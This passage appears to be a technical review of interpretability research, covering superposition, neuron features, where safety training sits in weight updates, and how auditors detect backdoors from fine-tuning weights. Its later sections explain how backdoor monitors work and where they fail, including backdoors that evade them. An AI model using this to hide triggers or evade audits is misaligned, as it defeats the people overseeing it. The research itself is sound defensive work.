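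Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends this to a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

The model has about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the 70% estimated to have the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The weights with the greatest estimated effect overwhelmingly helped the predictions, but large weights were not reliably useful.

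This is direct evidence of superposition in trained weights. The pruning simplifies little, though, because the 15% of weights that remain still number about 50 million, 17 times the model's parameter count. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give a sparser description.

Discarding small singular values can't replace this pruning. All the direct weights from tokens and positions to outputs pass through 256 dimensions, so the 5,120 × 4,096 table of these weights has rank at most 256, and changing one entry also changes others. Discarding singular values lowers the rank further, which makes it even harder to keep "E" after "IN" while removing "utions".

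Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities away from such complete descriptions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now works more on monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, partly because current safety work needs it.

### Neurons as features

If individual neurons are already good features, there is less need for any of these decompositions inside the feed-forward step. The evidence that they are has become much stronger. In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

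Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. If this holds generally, a network that runs out of room may represent broader features instead of packing in more features.

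Many neurons that appeared to detect a mixture of things had a history that explained it. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function.

Other work supports neurons as units of computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related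 concepts. In a second part of the same work (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with single neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

How many neurons a model needs for each token is less settled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in those blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Many of these neurons must be only moderately active, and a neuron's strongest activations, which are the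 easiest to describe, may not explain what it contributes at moderate levels.

### How much superposition is left to undo

If the neurons were clean, researchers could read features directly from their activations, and there would be little superposition to undo at that point in the network.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons all write to the same 4,096-dimensional activation vector between layers, or 112 neurons per dimension. Neurons' outputs keep their meaning across layers, so the model can't prevent these outputs from overlapping by using a different code in each layer. Many neurons may write the same concept, so there could be far fewer distinct features than neurons, but nobody has established how many fewer.

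If Llama 3.1 8B needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token, about 3,100 neurons per layer would write to the activation vector at once. If their directions were random, the earlier guarantee for typical inputs would cover linear recovery of only about 34 separate activations. The true limit may be higher, but the gap is large enough that later layers probably respond to combinations of neurons rather than to each one separately. In that case, even a clear description of every neuron would not show which combinations the next layer uses.

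Neurons that each represent one concept are also evidence against reading the singular vectors of a down matrix as features. Llama's down matrix has 3.5 times as many columns (one per neuron) as output singular vectors. If each column represents one concept, most of those concepts can appear in the singular vectors only mixed with others.

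## Can spectra show where safety-relevant behaviour is stored?

Spectra can show which directions in a model's weights changed most during safety training. In at least one model, six of those directions per matrix are enough to reproduce its refusals of harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether any directions affect only safety-relevant behaviour, and the most thorough test so far found none.

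### Why researchers study the update

A chat model starts as a base model that only predicts text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. For each matrix, the weight update is

ΔW = W_aligned − W_base.

W mostly reflects what the model learned from its original text, whereas ΔW contains only what the further training changed.

A small update ΔW to a weight matrix W barely affects its large singular values because, by Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W moves by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. Earlier researchers had found that the effective rank of W stays nearly the same after safety and instruction training, and took this as a sign that the training is superficial. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, tested that reasoning with random updates of the same size as real ones. The random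 updates also left the effective rank almost unchanged, even when they cut a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 60% to 5%.

The singular value decomposition of the update is more useful. When a matrix receives an activation vector a, the update adds

ΔW a = Σ σ_i ⟨v_i, a⟩ u_i

to its output. The input vector v_i determines which activations trigger the change, and the output vector u_i is what the matrix then writes. Researchers often take the k output vectors with the largest singular values as a candidate "safety subspace". If U_k is the matrix with these vectors as columns, then P = U_kU_kᵀ projects any other update onto the subspace.

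The subspace is only a candidate for where safety-relevant behaviour is stored, because the same training usually also teaches the model how to format an answer and when to ask the user a question. A large singular value means that training changed a direction a lot, whatever the reason. Each u_i may not be a single feature either, since singular vectors match features only when the features are nearly perpendicular and differ in strength.

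### Low rank by design

Many safety updates have low rank because the training method allows nothing else. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product is the update:

ΔW = BA.

The rank of a LoRA update ΔW can't exceed r, which is chosen before training. With r = 16, the update to a query matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has at least 4,080 singular values of exactly zero, whether or not the training data contains refusals. The update's low rank is therefore not evidence about safety-relevant behaviour.

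Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight freely, imposes no such limit. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models on several kinds of data, with the same optimiser settings, and compared the updates with the difference between two random initialisations. One comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In a control run, Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, so they carried no information about which answer was better. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with ranks as a percentage of the maximum.

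| Update | Effective rank | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 82% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 81% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Python code | 82% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 75% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO, real preferences | 81% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 81% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 93% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

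All the updates have a few strong directions and a long tail, so their effective rank is close to that of noise while their stable rank is far lower. But the shape of the spectrum doesn't distinguish instruction training from training on Wikipedia, or real preferences from meaningless ones, and the most concentrated update came from training on scrambled text.

The difference between two models can look like a fine-tuning update even when neither was fine-tuned from the other. Altaf found that a released version of OLMo 2 1B, labelled as the fine-tuned model, didn't descend from the main released version of the base model. Their difference had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real update. Storing weights in a 16-bit format can also distort the measurement. In Altaf's first attempts, rounding left 77–98% of the weights unchanged.

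So a concentrated update is no evidence that safety is localised. To show that it is, researchers have to change the directions in which the update is concentrated and see how the model behaves.

### Six directions that restore refusals

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, did this with Llama 2 7B. They trained it with DPO on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it complies with. To find out how much of the update the model's safety needed, they added only the strongest directions of each ΔW to the base model. Six per matrix brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. (They call this number the "effective rank", although it comes from a test of behaviour and not from a formula for the spectrum.)

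This is good evidence that a small part of the update is enough for refusals. Six random directions out of 4,096 would retain only about 0.15% of an update's energy on average.

Perin and colleagues also wanted to explain why later training, even on harmless data, often makes a model less safe. They measured how much of the update lies in the safety subspace before and after the later update ΔW_ft:

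R_align = ‖P ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

R_ft = ‖P(ΔW + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW + ΔW_ft‖.

They took four versions of the model, which had received between 22,500 and 65,600 examples of safety training, and trained each on maths problems. R_ft was lower than R_align in every version, and the versions with a smaller drop stayed safer.

A drop in this measure is weak evidence that later training erased safety information, because almost any added update would cause one. P projects onto the directions that hold the most energy of ΔW, so an unrelated update lowers their share of the total. Suppose the top six directions hold 30% of the energy of ΔW, which makes R_align about 0.55. Adding a random update of the same size lowers the share to about 15% and the measure to 0.39, without removing anything from the subspace. The measure's correlation with safety could also have another explanation. More safety training probably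 produces a larger ΔW, so later training lowers the measure less, and it could make the model more robust for other reasons.

Their intervention is more convincing. LoX strengthens the top six directions before anyone trains the model further:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + 1.25 · P ΔW.

After further training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the attack success rate was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. After training on openly harmful examples, it was 9% with LoX and 63% without. The model learned maths about as well with LoX as without it (36.5% accuracy compared with 37.1%). These directions clearly matter for safety, but they may matter for other things too. The preference data also rewarded helpfulness, and the helpfulness score after training on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX (2.23 compared with 2.07).

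### A subspace from activations

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, look for the safety subspace in a model's activations instead of in the update. Their aim is to repair chat models that have become less safe during later training. They start with a "safety vector", the weight difference between a safe model and an unsafe counterpart, and keep only the part of it that lies in the subspace:

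1. They run 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the safe model and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
2. They standardise these outputs and compute their singular value decomposition.
3. They keep the r strongest output directions and project the safety vector onto them.
4. They add the result to the model that needs repair.

To choose r for each matrix, they use an entropy measure. If p_i is the share of the outputs' energy in direction i, they compute

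H_r = −Σ_{i≤r} p_i ln p_i

and keep the smallest r for which H_r exceeds a chosen fraction of the total entropy. This rule can keep far more directions than the phrase "low-rank" suggests. For the earlier spectrum with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, a threshold of 80% keeps 78 of the 100 directions, though the strongest one alone has half of the energy. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, refusal rates came close to 100% only when the threshold was above about 80%.

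After Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to classify news articles, it refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Repairing it with the projected safety vector raised refusals to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. An older method that adds the whole safety vector raised refusals to only 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%.

They also tested more directly whether safety can be separated from general ability. They trained the same model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the projected part of this update to the original model, the refusal rate was again 98% and the instruction-following score was 81.9.

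Zhou and colleagues conclude that the subspace is separate from the model's general abilities. The result shows that the update's benefit can be separated from its damage. But projecting an update also makes it smaller, and a smaller update might do less damage whichever directions it uses. A control experiment could project the same update onto the strongest activation directions for ordinary requests, with the same number of directions and the same final size. This would show whether it matters that the original directions came from harmful requests.

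### Safety updates that avoid the main directions

A third argument for localisation concerns how safety updates relate to the weights they modify. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained three chat models on refusals only, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and the accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

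| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0.05% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 0.05% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B, full | 0% | 6.3% |

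Full fine-tuning made the models slightly safer but ruined two of them for general use, partly because they began to refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning with LoRA preserved most of their abilities.

Mou and colleagues attribute this to the directions of the updates. The LoRA updates were largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, whereas the full fine-tuning updates were not. They argue that a safety update that avoids the directions the model already uses can't interfere with its existing abilities. They also found that LoRA updates for safety were more orthogonal than those for code or finance, and harmed general performance less.

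Near-orthogonality is unremarkable by itself because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The comparison with code and finance is more informative because it holds the training method fixed. LoRA and full fine-tuning updates differ in rank and direction, and often in size, so any of these could explain the difference in damage.

Even with orthogonal outputs, an update can also change ordinary behaviour. If ordinary questions produce a large ⟨v_i, a⟩, the matrix writes along u_i, which can affect later layers even if the original matrix never wrote in that direction. To protect general performance, the update needs input vectors v_i for which ⟨v_i, a⟩ is large on harmful requests and close to zero on other text. Experiments with small singular values have also shown that a model depends on more than the main directions of W.

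### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety subspaces contain anything specific to safety, using five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. In most tests, they took the subspace from the difference between each base model and its released chat version. Because that difference includes much besides safety, they repeated the tests with base models they had trained only on safe answers.

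They then trained the chat models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, and projected these later updates onto the safety subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update. The share of an update's energy inside the subspace is

‖P ΔW_ft‖² / ‖ΔW_ft‖².

For both updates, it grew in proportion to the number of directions k and was about the same as for random subspaces of the same size. Neither update was concentrated in the directions that safety training had changed most.

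The projected updates did affect behaviour differently. Ponkshe and colleagues measured maths accuracy on GSM8K and had another model rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of the later training's effect that remained when they kept only a quarter of the directions, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Maths, top directions | Maths, random directions | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
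|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Here "random directions" come from a random matrix of the same shape. A further control used randomly chosen singular vectors of the safety update instead of the top ones, and its results were similar to those from the random matrix.

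Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, and that any change along them therefore has a large effect on behaviour. In the two smallest models, the top directions amplified both kinds of learning about equally. In the other three, they amplified harmful learning more than maths learning. This difference is uncertain, because full training on maths raised accuracy by only 7 to 11 percentage points in those models, and the sampling error of each accuracy is about one point. The results are strong evidence against a subspace that serves only safety, but they do not rule out one that matters somewhat more to safety than to maths.

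They next tested whether the subspace could act as a filter. They trained the models on maths data with some harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the update inside the safety subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together, whereas a useful filter would reduce harmfulness much more. Removing the top directions also hurt maths more than removing random ones. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores and the share of harmless requests refused stayed stable, so neither a general loss of ability nor a habit of refusing everything explains the result.

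### How much do the updates overlap?

Another set of directions, outside the top of the safety update, might still be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest output singular vectors that hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ vectors of two updates, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

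It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

Random subspaces overlap too. In d dimensions, a random direction of length one has an expected squared projection of k₂/d onto a k₂-dimensional subspace. Adding this up over k₁ directions gives k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives the chance level:

max(k₁, k₂) / d.

With 400 and 1,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.24. It is much higher when the directions are chosen to hold a large share of the energy. Altaf's instruction update needed about 54% of its directions to hold 90% of its energy, so for two square matrices with updates like that, an overlap of about 0.54 would be expected by chance.

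All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The largest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates in the released chat models, and between the maths and safety updates in the models trained only on safe answers. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect the safety and harmful updates to overlap most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions and the measure ignores signs. The pattern for the chat models held in every layer of all five, and the main findings also held for a model that had learned safety through DPO.

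Part of the overlap between the maths and harmful updates could come from the experiment's design. Both updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the developers had produced the original safety update with far more training of other kinds. But a shared starting point doesn't explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers. The maths and harmful updates shared a starting point there too, yet the maths update overlapped more with the safety update than with the harmful one.

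The training method can also change the directions greatly. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the ten strongest output directions of updates from different training methods. The median smallest angle was 6.7 degrees between supervised fine-tuning and the method closest to it, but 54.6 degrees between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where the largest angle was close to 90 degrees. These updates came from reasoning training, but if safety training behaves similarly, a subspace from one training method may miss much of what another method changes.

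Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety region in activations either. They compared activations at the last generated token for maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts. In some models, the activations for maths problems overlapped more with those for one of the harmful sets than the activations for the two harmful sets did with each other. This weakens the argument that the strongest activation directions for harmful requests are specific to safety, although Zhou and colleagues recorded activations from prompts paired with refusals and standardised them first.

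### Important for safety or only for safety

Perin and colleagues show that certain directions are important for safety, because adding them restores refusals and strengthening them makes refusals last. Ponkshe and colleagues show that the top directions of safety updates are also important for other learning. The same six directions can matter for both, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

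The conflict with Zhou and colleagues and with Mou and colleagues is more serious, because they do claim that safety is separate from general ability. But the experiments still measure different parts of an update. The overlap test and the projections use only the output vectors u_i, not the input vectors v_i, which determine when the update acts. Suppose one update makes a matrix write a direction for "begin with a short, firm statement" in response to harmful requests, and another makes it write the same direction in response to maths problems. Their output subspaces are identical, so no projection onto outputs could separate them. Yet adding the safety update would leave answers to maths problems unchanged, because those problems don't trigger it.

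This would explain how a safety update can be easy to add even though no output subspace is specific to safety, but nobody has shown that this happens in these models. To test it, researchers could repeat the overlap comparison on the input side and check whether harmful requests activate the input vectors of safety updates more than ordinary requests do.

Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are compatible with activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Steering shows that refusals in a given model are very sensitive to some directions, but not that those directions affect only refusals or stay the same when the model learns something new. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a nonlinear way.

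Strengthening important directions can preserve a model's safety during later training even if those directions serve several purposes. But a filter that blocks all changes in a supposed safety subspace will also block useful learning, in proportion to how much that learning relies on the same subspace.

### Monitoring behaviours learned in fine-tuning

Auditors may only need the update to show whether fine-tuning taught a model something unexpected, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Ordinary tests rarely find one because the testers don't know the trigger, but the weights have to change for the model to learn it.

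*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors a model using the top 20 output singular vectors of the update to each attention output matrix and each down matrix. While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation vector and each of these singular vectors. It records the range of values in ordinary conversations and flags a conversation with values outside that range.

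They also derive a limit on false alarms. If n ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum or minimum for a given direction is at most 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n.

A 32-layer model has 40 × 32 = 1,280 monitored directions, so this guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be much lower because many directions reach their extremes in the same conversations.

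Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, which varied in training method and trigger. In eight of them, it flagged 93–100% of the conversations that contained the trigger. False alarms were below 1% on both ordinary conversations and MMLU questions. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, and only 27% before the model began to answer. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were already common in the ordinary conversations. They report a much better result with different words. They also tested three models trained to forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten topic in two of these models, but only 36% in the third.

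The same directions can help describe a model whose training data is secret. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model summarise the conversations with the most extreme values on each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test with prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but didn't predict the order of the other two.

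It can also miss what a model learned. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. They suggest that including data in training doesn't always change behaviour. A more basic limit is that this kind of audit finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so the summaries can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

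### Reading the update as words

Three papers from November 2026 try to avoid this limit by translating weight updates into tokens. Each assumes that the auditor has both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and converted the weight update into a one-page list of the tokens that the update affected most. A language model then read the list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made generated code send its web requests to the wrong host. The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

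The singular vectors alone revealed both the original and the replacement part of the host name in only 10 of 17 backdoored models that Bulut used during development. In a typical layer, the top 16 held only 15–19% of the energy of the update to the down matrix. The page therefore also lists tokens affected by the complete update to the last layer's feed-forward step.

A flag is less reliable when backdoors are rare. If 1% of fine-tuned models had this backdoor, Bulut's detection rates would mean that only about 28% of flagged models were backdoored. Other backdoors were harder to find, and the reader missed all 12 models in which the backdoor changed a single character. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA models. When it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it found 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. Reading weights was therefore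 no better than a small test that runs the model, at least for this backdoor.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that inspect weights, activations or outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. For the weights, they converted the top four output singular vectors of each update into tokens using the J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a direction in one layer affects the final output. A word that identified the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. On the ordinary backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. Each kind of method failed on some backdoors designed to evade it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues found none that an auditor could rely on alone.

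Their success rate is not a detection rate, because they knew in advance which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to recognise it among many lists of tokens. They also trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but led to normal answers. Some apparent signs of a backdoor also appeared in these controls, so those signs reflected the training prompts rather than the hidden behaviour.

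Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour. The method ranks every token by how strongly the updates to the early layers act on it. The raw ranking is almost useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes. After this correction, the top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate detection test, the method flagged 2 of 6 clean models, but none after Khilar rescaled the updates to a common size. The method failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

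Khilar then restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, although it should have stopped working if these weights stored it. The update to these weights had revealed the trigger, but the model didn't need that update to respond to it.
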